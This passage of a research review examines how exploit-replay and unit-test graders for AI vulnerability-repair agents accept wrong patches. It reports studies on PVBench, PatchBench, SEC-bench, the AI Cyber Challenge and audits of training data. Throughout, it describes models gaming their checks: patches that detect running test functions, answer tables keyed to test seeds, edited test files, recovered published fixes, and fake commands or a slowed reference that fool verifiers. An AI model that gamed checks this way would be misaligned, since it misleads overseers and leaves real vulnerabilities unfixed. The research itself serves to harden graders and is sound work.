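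Models also do this without being told to. The audit examined the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. One accepted patch skips any item whose path contains `root[4]['b'][2]`, the exact path that the test checks, so it would fail a test that used a different list.

### Recognising the test

A patch can also check whether a test is running instead of changing how the code handles input. In one example from the same audit, the task was to stop astropy, a Python library for astronomers, from wrapping certain arrays in a class called `NdarrayMixin`. The patch searches the call stack, the chain of functions currently running, for `test_ndarray_mixin` or `test_structured_masked_column`. If it finds either one, it skips the wrapping. Otherwise astropy behaves as it did before.

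This patch fails in any ordinary use of the library, because an astronomer's own code does not contain functions with those names. It would also have failed if the two tests had been renamed. The audit found the failure by running the example from the bug report in a separate script. As with the flag, the model that wrote the patch had been told to cheat.

The next case, another of the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, involved no such instruction. Programs that use random numbers are hard to test because their output differs from run to run. Developers usually fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, so that it always produces the same sequence and a test can check for an exact answer. The patch checks whether the generator's state came from one of the test's seeds. If so, it returns the answer from a table that the model had written into the code. A test with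 a different seed exposes the patch.

The developers had kept each of these attempts because it made the task's tests pass, so the seed table became an example for the next model to imitate. Other language models judged the patch wrong after reviewing the results of running it alongside the reference fix. No person labelled these cases, but there is little room to dispute that a table of answers keyed to the test's seeds is wrong.

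The graders in all these cases were unit tests, not exploits. An exploit replay has at least as many fixed features that a patch could recognise, because the harness usually runs the same file in the same container every time. A patch that compared its input with the known exploit and stopped only on an exact match would pass the replay rule, but changing one byte of the exploit would show that the flaw was still there.

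### Changing the test instead of the program

Every patch described so far edits the program. An agent that can also write to the grading files can weaken an assertion (the line of a test that states what must be true), delete the exploit or replace it with a harmless file, or break the harness so that a failed run counts as a pass. In terms of the replay rule, the grader records flaw(*P<sub>p</sub>*, *e*) = 0 because *e* never ran properly.

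Running a clean copy of the original exploit with an intact harness exposes such a patch. Repeating the benchmark builders' check that the exploit works on the unpatched program would also reveal a broken harness.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, suggests how the behaviour arises. She gave eight frontier models nine hard programming problems whose defective checkers could reject correct solutions. Of 360 runs without any countermeasure, 85 were hacks, including 50 in which the model hardcoded answers and 35 in which it changed the test files. Hacking was close to zero when the same models worked on problems with sound checkers. Those rates come from tests that an honest solution may not be able to pass, so they don't apply to exploit tests in general. But security graders can be defective too, and an agent whose correct patch keeps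 failing is in a similar position.

### Recovering the published fix

Benchmarks usually draw on flaws that developers have already repaired in public, so an agent may be able to find the fix. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports three such cases from tests by researchers at Northwestern University. One agent with web access fetched the developers' fix within its first four tool calls, then later cited the page and stated that its patch followed the same approach. Another searched the project's full version history for an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. In an early version of the test setup, a third agent read a configuration file that pointed to the reference patch, and its edits matched the patch exactly.

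The researchers considered searching the version history a reasonable move that a human developer would also make. The configuration file is different because it existed only for grading.

A model may also have seen the fix in training, though this is harder to establish. Shen and colleagues describe a patch that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote for a bug in OpenEXR, an image library. The agent added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. The comment and error message differ, and the agent also changed a loop limit. Shen and colleagues regard the resemblance as a possible sign of memorization.

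A patch may also match the reference fix for an innocent reason, since two competent programmers may well add the same missing boundary check in the same place. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that when the attacking model did not see the reference fix, 28 of the 91 test-passing patches that it offered as cheats were the reference fix. The model had included the words "minimal true fix" in the name of one of them. According to the audit, either memorization or the shortness of the correct fix could explain these matches.

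A fix that the agent recovers rather than works out is still correct, so it should pass exploit replay, and no input to the program can distinguish the two. But recovered fixes make the score a less accurate measure of skill, and rewarding them can teach the model to look for answers instead of diagnosing flaws. One remedy is to test agents on flaws with no published fix. Shen and colleagues instead move old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and alter the surrounding lines, so that a remembered patch no longer fits word for word.

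### Overfitting and intent

The mruby patch could be an honest mistake. An agent that relied on the sanitizer report alone would put its check in the virtual machine, and human developers also release security fixes that leave another way to trigger the flaw. The astropy patch cannot be a misunderstanding of the bug, because the bug has nothing to do with the names of test functions. Calling a patch "overfitted" describes only what it does, while calling it gaming means that the model was trying to pass the test rather than fix the bug.

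A patch's diff, the list of lines it changes, is often the best evidence that it passes the exploit test without repairing the flaw. The table gives the condition each patch depends on.

| Patch | Condition in the code | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| mruby | Is this value an array? | repair the flaw |
| PHP `range()` | Is each endpoint a string? | repair the flaw |
| `--untrusted-args` | Is the argument one of these two? | pass the tests without solving the task |
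| astropy | Is one of these two test functions running? | pass the tests without solving the task |
| Seed table | Did the random numbers come from the test's seeds? | solve the task |

The conditions in the mruby and PHP patches are misplaced or too strict, but they make sense in any run of the program, while those in the astropy patch and the seed table make sense only if a test is running. The flag is less clear because a programmer could sincerely believe that only two arguments were dangerous, so the diff would leave room for doubt without the instruction.

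*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ordinary programming tasks. In one task, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than a baseline, and the tests compared only the two lengths. If the snapshot was too large, the model's code cut it off one byte short of the baseline, with a comment that this will "just force it to be strictly smaller". The resulting data can't be decompressed. In the other task, the model had to implement assignment to list slices. Its code writes each value into the list while still reading from the same list, so reversing the list 1, 2, 3 in place with `a[::-1] = a` gives 1, 2, 1. Both pieces of code passed their tests, but the second looks like a common oversight.

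Other diffs give little evidence of why the model made a change. In one training attempt in the audit, a patch to a login service removed its checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method, and the tests accepted it. The model may have removed the checks because they were in the way, or because it misread the task.

The transcript, which records the model's reasoning and actions, can sometimes reveal hacking that the exploit test misses. For recovered fixes, the tool calls in it are usually the only evidence that the agent fetched the answer, because the patch itself looks normal. But reasoning is easy to misread. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, worked with 103 transcripts of a Qwen model on tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. A judge model had marked passages as hacking, but the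 researchers had to judge them a second time, because some only discussed a possible hack, and in some the model went on to reject it. A transcript that shows no hacking does not rule it out either. Gomez points to earlier research in which models used information that they never mentioned in their visible reasoning.

Testing a patch on slightly changed inputs provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the code. The most informative changes, such as renaming a test function or choosing another random seed, have nothing to do with the flaw. A patch that stops working after such a change was relying on the test. If the patch survives these changes and fails only when the attack takes another route, as the mruby patch does with arrays, it is more likely that the diagnosis stopped at the crash and missed the underlying flaw.

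Gomez, who fixed her definition before the analysis, counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer or modifies the test files, regardless of intent. One language model reads the submitted code for hardcoded answers, and a separate check flags any change to the test files. A run with altered test files counts even if the solution is correct. Under this definition, the seed table is reward hacking and the mruby patch isn't.

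Her experiment also offers indirect evidence that many of the hacks were deliberate. She gave the models a written policy against hardcoding and changing tests, and a tool for reporting broken tests. Hacking fell from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%, and six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. The number of problems they solved did not change significantly. If the hacks had been honest misunderstandings of the problem, a rule against cheating should not have prevented so many of them.

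Exploit replay does not distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate hack because it uses none of this evidence. The mruby check and a patch that recognises the exploit file both score 1, and if the score is a training reward, both become more likely. The difference matters little to the program's users, since the flaw is still there and the maintainers believe it is gone. It matters more to whoever trains the model, because more time or a better description of the flaw might help a model that stops at the crash site but would not help one that has learned to look for the test.

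## What happens when accepted patches are scored again with stricter checks

To measure how often exploit replay accepts a wrong patch, researchers rescore the accepted patches with checks that the repair agent never saw. Several groups did this in 2026, and each found that many of the patches were wrong. Some checks test whether another input still triggers the flaw, while others test whether the patch changed legitimate behaviour, so a high failure rate alone does not show how many of the patched programs an attacker could still exploit.

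### Tests that developers wrote with their own fix

When maintainers fix a bug, they usually add a test to keep it from coming back. Yu and colleagues built PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities for which maintainers had added such a test. The vulnerabilities come from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, the LLVM compiler and CPython, the standard Python interpreter. PVBench leaves out any fix that also changed what the program can do, because its test might require a feature that the unpatched program never had.

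Three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and a multi-language version of SWE-agent, then tried to fix the vulnerabilities. Each system ran with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, five times per vulnerability, for 6,270 attempts in total. In 2,952 attempts, the patch stopped the PoC and passed all the project's existing tests, so it satisfied both halves of the replay rule. Of those patches, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the maintainers' new test. The failure rate ranged from 32.3% for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 to 49.8% for San2Patch with the same model.

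The new tests are the PoC<sup>+</sup> tests described earlier for PHP's `range()`, which run the exploit and also check for the right result. Yu and colleagues sort them by where that check takes place:

- **Output checking** compares what the program prints with a stored copy. For libxml2, an XML library, one test feeds in a schema with an element that substitutes for itself and expects a particular error message about circularity.
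- **Intermediate checking** suits libraries, where the exploit is a short program that calls library functions in sequence. The test for HDF5, a library for scientific data, checks the return value of each call and requires the call that used to crash to return a failure code.
- **Self checking** suits interpreters, where the exploit is a script and the developers write assertions into it. In CPython, `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` used to crash the interpreter. The test now requires it to raise a `TypeError`.

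A patch reaches these tests only after it has stopped the original exploit, and the tests mostly rerun the same input. A failure therefore usually means that the patched program responds differently from the developers' version, not that the vulnerability remains. The difference can matter a great deal, as it did for `range()`, or it can be trivial. For example, a CPython patch that rejected the bad argument with a `ValueError` would be just as secure but would still fail.

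Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 failing patches with the developers' fixes. They attributed 680 failures to a violation of the program's specification, 515 to an incorrect root cause and 55 to poor coding practice. Their categories don't include sound patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so the tests' false rejection rate is unknown. The label "incorrect root cause" is stronger than its definition, which is only that the patch edited a different function from the developers' patch.

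Their example for that label is still convincing. Python's `ast` module represents source code as a tree, and the specification requires every type of node to have a list called `_fields`. A script that deleted the list and then created a node crashed the interpreter. The generated patch added a null check in the general-purpose function where the crash occurred. The developers instead changed the code that creates the node so that it raises an error if the list is missing.

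One of the "poor practice" patches may leave the flaw in place. LLVM computed the end of a memory range by adding a size to an offset, and the sum could overflow. The generated patch does the addition and then checks that the result is larger than the offset. Signed overflow is undefined in C++, so an optimizing compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check. The patch could then work in one build and fail in another.

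The researchers also read the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests. They judged 1,266 (74%) equivalent to the developers' fix and another 264 correct but slower or clumsier. The remaining 172 (10%) were wrong. Some of these allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index no longer ran past the end, and others deleted the assertion that had failed. PVBench has 40 reachable assertions, flaws that let an attacker make the program stop itself by violating a condition that should always hold, and deleting one line is enough to stop the crash. In total, 1,422 of the 2,952 accepted patches (48%) failed either the new tests or the manual review.

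More attempts would not have helped with many of the vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209, every accepted patch failed the new tests, even with up to 30 attempts per vulnerability. For another 65, every accepted patch passed. Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the vulnerability than on the tool. The 2,952 patches are also not independent evidence, because up to 30 of them are for the same bug. Both models date from 2025, so the 42.3% is weak evidence of how current agents perform.

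### A near-perfect score on SEC-bench

Shen and colleagues tested much newer models. SEC-bench has 300 tasks and accepts a patch if the original PoC no longer triggers the flaw. Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. The researchers doubted that the agent had repaired nearly every flaw, so they looked into two other explanations.

One possibility was that the models had seen the published fixes in training. To test this, Shen and colleagues adapted CodeBLEU to compare only the changed lines and the surrounding code that affects them. They treated a score above 0.75 as a close match, a threshold that produced no false positives on 100 pairs of patches labelled by three security researchers. On SEC-bench, 22.0% of Codex's patches closely matched the developers' fix, as did 27.7% of those from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, and 24.3% of those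 from OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average was 25%, compared with 11% when the same models received only the vulnerable code and could not run anything.

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents give the model better context, which helps it recall the old fix. But an agent that can explore the code and test its edits should also find the right fix more often, which would produce more matches by coincidence. Shen and colleagues don't claim to have proved memorization, since the training data of commercial models is not public.

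The other explanation was that agents patch where the program crashes. On SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash trace, the chain of calls in the sanitizer report. On the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was outside the trace, 64% of Codex's patches still changed a function on the trace and passed the PoC.

### PatchBench: moved flaws and many more inputs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, to reduce both problems. They started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible old vulnerabilities, and kept only those where the developers' fix lies off the crash trace. They reversed each fix to recover the edit that introduces the flaw, and searched the project's history for the newest version in which that edit still applied and the PoC still worked. In that version they renamed variables, rewrote loops, reordered statements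 and restructured the code around the flaw.

They also checked the developers' fixes by hand and removed tasks whose fix did not repair the flaw. In Skia, a graphics library, the change that ARVO listed as the repair of a buffer overflow had only altered the width of a data type. This changed how the fuzzer's input was read, so the PoC stopped working, but the overflow was still there. The task had still passed the usual check that the exploit works before the fix and fails after it.

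The score uses two sets of inputs per task. To generate them, Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. The directed fuzzer, which follows the path of the known exploit up to some branch and then departs from it, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The ordinary fuzzer found a median of four. The crashing set contains inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the program with the reference patch, and the benign set contains inputs that crash neither.

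A patch passes the security check if no input in the crashing set produces a sanitizer error. It passes the behaviour check if the patched program does not crash on any benign input, produces the same output as the program with the reference patch, and passes every unit test that the reference patch passes. A patch solves the task if it passes both checks.

Eleven agents took the test, each with a budget of $5 per task, except one multi-agent system that had $20. They could run the original PoC as often as they liked but had no web access. The table shows results for five of them as percentages of the 213 tasks. Buttercup is a repair system that the security company Trail of Bits built for a government competition. In this test it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

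| Agent | Stops the PoC | Passes security check | Passes behaviour check | Solved (both checks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

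On average the agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3%, so scoring by replay alone overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. A larger budget made little difference, as Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5% when Shen and colleagues raised its limit to $15 and then stayed there up to $25. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

Some of the wrongly accepted patches were still exploitable, while others blocked the known exploits but changed what the program does. Codex stopped the PoC in 207 tasks and solved 126, which leaves 81 false acceptances. It passed the security check in 174 tasks, and every patch that passes this check also stops the original PoC. So 33 of the 81 patches left the flaw open to some other input, and the other 48 closed it against every known input but changed the program's behaviour. Claude Code had 47 patches that were still exploitable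 and 40 that only changed behaviour. A grader that added more exploits but no behaviour check would have missed more than half of Codex's bad patches.

Shen and colleagues read the failed patches and found that the most common fault was a local guard near the crash, which appeared in 41 of Codex's 81 failed patches. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays. Since only 33 of the 81 patches failed the security check, at least eight of the 41 local guards stopped every crashing input and failed only on behaviour.

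Other patches removed or altered a feature. Claude Code repaired an overflow in assimp, a library that loads 3D models, by rewriting a loop with a new counter, which changed the number of faces in the loaded model. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, which identifies network traffic, by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Fewer patches rejected too much input, because the agents' checks were usually too narrow and specific to the PoC.

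Comparing outputs could reject a sound patch over an irrelevant difference, but Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all of them were wrong. Some incomplete patches still passed every check. About nine of Codex's 126 passing patches (7.1%) left part of the root cause in place, and rejecting them would lower its score to roughly 55%.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks where the crash site is a misleading place to put a fix, so the factor of 1.83 applies to flaws of that kind. In SEC-bench, the fix is off the crash trace in only 92 of 300 tasks. The overstatement would probably be smaller over an unselected set of vulnerabilities, because a guard at the crash is often the correct repair, but the study has no such set for comparison.

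PatchBench appears to have removed the copied fixes. Between 0% and 1.4% of the three agents' patches closely matched the reference patch, compared with 25% on SEC-bench. Codex solved 126 tasks with no close matches, so a correct fix doesn't have to resemble the reference. Coincidence is therefore a less likely explanation for the matches on SEC-bench, although the fixes in PatchBench are harder and may leave more room for variation.

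### How replay misranks agents

In PatchBench, replay overstates agents' success by factors ranging from 1.57 for the weakest agent to 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5. If the factor were the same for every agent, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right.

OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth of eleven agents on replay and eighth on tasks solved. It stopped the PoC in 205 tasks (96.2%), while Buttercup stopped it in 154 (72.3%). Despite having 51 more accepted patches, OpenHands solved one task fewer, with 90 (42.3%) to Buttercup's 91 (42.7%).

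Buttercup's one-task lead is no evidence that it is better. Nor is Gemini 3.5 Flash's four-task lead over GPT-5 in the same framework, where it stopped 39 fewer PoCs. The comparison does show that an agent can have a large lead on replay and no lead in correct patches. Four agents scored between 96.2% and 98.1% on replay but solved between 42.3% and 59.2% of tasks, so replay can hardly separate the agents at the top of the table.

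Buttercup's replay score is low because in 23.5% of the tasks its code-search component found nothing useful and the system produced no patch. Of its patches that passed the PoC, 59% were correct, against 44% for OpenHands with GPT-5. A maintainer who has to review every submission might well prefer Buttercup. Replay gives zero to both missing and failing patches, and full marks to a wrong patch that passes, so it favours agents that always submit something.

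### The AI Cyber Challenge

Trail of Bits built Buttercup for the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers had to score patch quality, with prize money at stake, and they wrote rules to discourage narrow patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the final, in which seven teams ran fully autonomous systems for about 143 hours. The scored part of the final contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on older vulnerabilities, so that the models could not have seen the fixes.

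A correct patch earned three to six points and an input that demonstrated a flaw earned one or two, because the organisers weighted each kind of submission by how much work it would save a developer. Points fell with time, and a patch submitted at the last minute was worth half. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if its own system had found an input that triggered the flaw, which held back teams that were good at patching but poor at finding bugs. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against every triggering input that any team had found. The other teams' inputs therefore served as held-out exploits, and a patch fitted to one team's input could fail on another's.

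The organisers also scaled a team's points on each challenge by its accuracy there, but the penalty was mild. A team lost 6% of its points if half of its submissions were wrong and 13% if 60% were wrong, so a speculative patch was often worth submitting. The penalty still changed the ranking. Only 31.7% of the patches submitted by the security company Theori were accurate, and the deduction moved it from ahead of Trail of Bits to 8.7 points behind.

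To prepare for hidden inputs, most teams tested a patch before submission on more triggering inputs than they had used while writing it. Two teams ran a short fuzzing campaign on the patched program, and three asked a language model whether the patch was superficial or missed the root cause.

According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a patching system for the same kind of competition, the organisers reviewed submitted patches by hand after the event, so passing the tests was not enough. Zhang, Park and colleagues had at least two security experts confirm the label of each patch in their analysis. Shen and colleagues cite that analysis as finding that, for Claude Code and Atlantis (the winning Team Atlanta's entry), between 16% and 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were semantically wrong.

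Claude Code is at the upper end of that range. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) summarises the earlier result, in which Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and about 62% of its plausible patches were correct. When the team repeated the exercise with agents from early 2026, the best ones repaired about 45 of the 63, and about 80% of their plausible patches were correct.

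The share of wrong patches among the accepted ones fell from 38% to about 20% as the models improved, with the same flaws and the same kind of review. This fits the earlier calculation that a weak check does less harm when the model is better. The measurement is rough because reviewing patches by hand is slow and the team ran each configuration only once. The 80% comes from around 56 plausible patches, so a handful of different verdicts would move it by several points. Unlike PatchBench's flaws, these were not selected for having their fix far from the crash.

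### Six recent vulnerabilities and a disputed grader

The password manager company 1Password published the study by Mierczuk and colleagues in August 2026. Its six vulnerabilities needed changes in several places and were so recent that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The vulnerabilities included a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which gives an attacker full control of a machine, and flaws in Chrome and the mail server Exim. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, across nine prompts and three set-ups. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix.

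That made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers discarded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the published fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches:

- 26.0% removed the vulnerability without unwanted side effects;
- 20.1% removed it but also changed unrelated behaviour, such as how the program parses expressions;
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

The researchers had expected more than 67% to fall in the top group. The share rose to 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance.

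The researchers also marked as fragile more than a third of the patches that did remove the vulnerability. For example, a flaw in Spring AI, a Java framework, let user input reach an expression evaluator that can run arbitrary code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, which blocks the attack string in the PoC. The researchers thought the right fix was a restricted evaluator that cannot run such code. On a separate page, 1Password states that 17% of the patches robustly fixed the underlying vulnerability.

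Because these figures cover every patch the models wrote, including those that would have failed a replay, they cannot be converted into an inflation factor like PatchBench's. They also rest on only six vulnerabilities, chosen for their difficulty. 1Password reports that results varied a great deal between them, so a thousand patches for one flaw give a precise result for that flaw but little evidence about any other.

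flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) criticizes the grading. It is a hostile blog post whose accusation of deliberate deception goes well beyond its evidence, but it cites specific sections of the full paper. By its account, the two models under test also graded the patches, and their verdicts matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders used the maintainers' fix as the standard. For Copy Fail, that fix contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in the next change. A structural comparison with the corrected code found 248 patches that reproduced the error, and the graders had caught 24 of them. For the Chrome flaw, roughly 40% of the patches that took the right approach had moved the vulnerability elsewhere, and the graders passed many of those as clean.

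If this is accurate, the 26% is probably too high for those two vulnerabilities. It may not be too high overall, because graders that are wrong a third of the time can also reject good patches. The effect of correct guidance is also uncertain, because flyingpenguin reports a 65.0% fix rate with it and 1Password's summary reports 31%, although both report about 15% with wrong guidance.

The Copy Fail error is one example of a wider problem with reference patches. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch, describes first fixes that were incomplete and others that created new flaws. For CVE-2018-7191, the developers added a check on a device name that opened a new vulnerability, and a later patch had to correct the check. Researchers often treat the code after the official fix as safe. When it isn't, a grader that compares patches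 with that code passes those that repeat the developers' mistake and may fail those that avoid it. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking each reference patch by hand.

### What re-scoring can and cannot establish

Every correct patch blocks the known exploit, so a replay score is an upper limit on the share of flaws that an agent has correctly repaired. The studies show that the true share can be far below this limit and that the gap differs between agents, even among those that pass nearly every replay. Replay alone is therefore not a sound way to compare strong agents. A single correction factor would not fix this, because the share of accepted patches that later failed stricter checks was 42% in PVBench, 39% for Codex in PatchBench and about 20% for the best agents on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. These figures reflect how the researchers chose their vulnerabilities as much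 as how good the agents are.

These studies don't measure the effect of training. They all scored patches from models that were already trained, and the developers have not published the training rewards in any detail. A model never trained on exploit tests might still put a guard at the crash site, because the sanitizer report points there and the agent can rerun the PoC and stop as soon as it no longer triggers the crash. GenProg produced many overfitted patches without any training.

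Re-scoring can estimate how often a model writes each type of patch before training, which is one input to the earlier calculation of what a replay reward does. On PatchBench, Codex wrote correct fixes for 59% of tasks, fixes that another input could defeat for 15%, and fixes that only changed behaviour for 23%. These shares are averages over different flaws, whereas a reward compares attempts at the same flaw. If the shares applied to every task, the simple model of reinforcement learning would predict that training on replay favours correct fixes, since they are the most common. On PVBench, for 59 vulnerabilities, replay would have rewarded only patches that failed the developers' test, but it would have done no visible harm for the 65 where all accepted patches passed.

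A finished set of patches can't show whether a model trained on such a mixture learns to guard the crash site and does the same in new programs, because that depends on how the training generalises. To find out, researchers would have to train at least two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with replay as its reward and the other with the stricter check, and then compare the patches the copies write for flaws that neither has seen.

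## Audits that attack the graders themselves

In an audit, a researcher asks a model to write a wrong solution that passes a task's tests. If the model succeeds, the tests accept at least one patch they should reject. Re-scoring can miss such patches because it only measures how often a grader was wrong about the patches that agents happened to submit. Even if these wrong patches are rare among ordinary submissions, they can still matter in training, because reinforcement learning samples many attempts at each task and rewards any that pass.

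### Asking a model for a wrong patch

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, by Shreshth Rajan, applies this method to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects that uses tests to check whether a model has resolved each one. Rajan gave the attacking model the issue, the tests that should go from failing to passing once the issue is fixed, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not write. The model proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the patches it was confident in through the benchmark's harness.

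A model told to cheat sometimes submits the real fix, so Rajan discarded any patch whose changed lines matched the reference patch. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which ones the issue mentions. The script ran twice on the reference version, to remove inputs whose results vary between runs, and once on each candidate patch. A task counts as hackable if some passing patch gives a different result from the reference on at least one input.

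| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it had only reproduced the reference fix, which leaves 11 of 49. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, did not compare the model's fixes with the reference fixes and reported all 14.

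With the same prompt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, 35 different tasks in all. The tests were the same ones Sonnet 4 had attacked, so a hackability rate depends on both the grader and the attacker. A low rate from a weak attacker therefore doesn't show that the grader will resist a more capable model later trained in the same environment.

The rates in the middle column probably overestimate the share of wrong patches, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. A person read the passing patches from the Sonnet 4 run and called them hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches. A model in training would not see the reference patch either, so the bottom row matches training more closely. The tasks are the first 50 in the dataset, minus one that didn't run properly, and come from only two projects, astropy and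 Django.

Rajan also tested whether hackable tasks inflate leaderboard scores. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because an attacker can only hack a task whose tests it can pass. Replacing the hacked tasks with every task that Sonnet 5.5 passed, honestly or not, gives a gap of 27.1 points. When Rajan pooled the three runs, hackable tasks still had a higher pass rate than other passable tasks (p = 0.014), so weak tests probably raise scores, but by much less than 28.6 points.

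Careful maintenance reduces the problem without removing it. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks and gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each with the tests hidden and one with them visible. The model hacked 23 of them. Rajan counted a patch as a hack only if it failed an extra test that the reference patch passes, rather than merely behaving differently. On another 35 tasks, the tests accepted a patch whose correctness remained undecided. The same attack hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks and tests written from scratch.

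These attacks can find only false acceptances. For false rejections, Rajan cites OpenAI's review of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions.

### Wrong fixes in data already used for training

The same comparison works on patches that nobody wrote as an attack. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, the open coding agent whose training data included the seed table, fine-tuned it on 5,016 attempts that had passed their tasks' tests. Rajan recovered the patch from 3,973 of these attempts, set aside 280 that matched the reference, and ran one of the remaining patches per task in 12 projects. Of the 873 that gave a usable result:

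- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input;
- 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes;
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5.

The drop from 169 to 60 shows how much counting differences from the reference can overstate the error. The reviewing model called 91 of the differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 and added 32 others. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. All the reviewers were models. Because the sample excludes patches identical to the reference, the share across all accepted attempts should be slightly lower.

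Rajan repeated the procedure on the attempts behind another open agent, trained on R2E-Gym, and found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches (5.4%). One of them sends a cookie to every subdomain of a website despite a setting meant to prevent that, a security mistake that the project's ordinary tests accepted. In NVIDIA's more recent Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan found 9 wrong fixes among 384 patches (2.3%) and treats this as a lower bound because each attempt received only two short probes. Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work in the same upstream change, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

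### Attacks on the harness

A grader also includes the machinery that runs the tests and reads the result. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. In these tasks, an agent sets up or repairs something on a computer, and a script called a verifier checks the outcome. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass without doing the work, and did not let the models read the verifier.

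A language model read the 4,848 passing attempts and marked 75% as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. By this count, 323 tasks (16%) were hackable. The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms, so the judge's false-alarm rate is probably below about 6%. This is weaker evidence than a test that the reference solution passes and the hack fails.

One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. An agent replaced `xrandr`, the command that lists the available resolutions, with a script that prints the three expected lines. Other agents installed empty packages under the right names or started a dummy process that looked like the display server. Checking that `xrandr` is genuine would not catch the other two methods.

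Zhong and colleagues repair verifiers in a loop. A "hacker" model attacks the verifier, a "fixer" model edits the verifier to reject the attack, and a "solver" model attempts the task honestly to confirm that real solutions still pass. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. Letting the hacker read the verifier helped it find attacks it would otherwise miss. In one task from KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast GPU code, the score was the reference's running time divided by the submission's. A hacker that had read the verifier slowed the reference down and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without that access found the trick.

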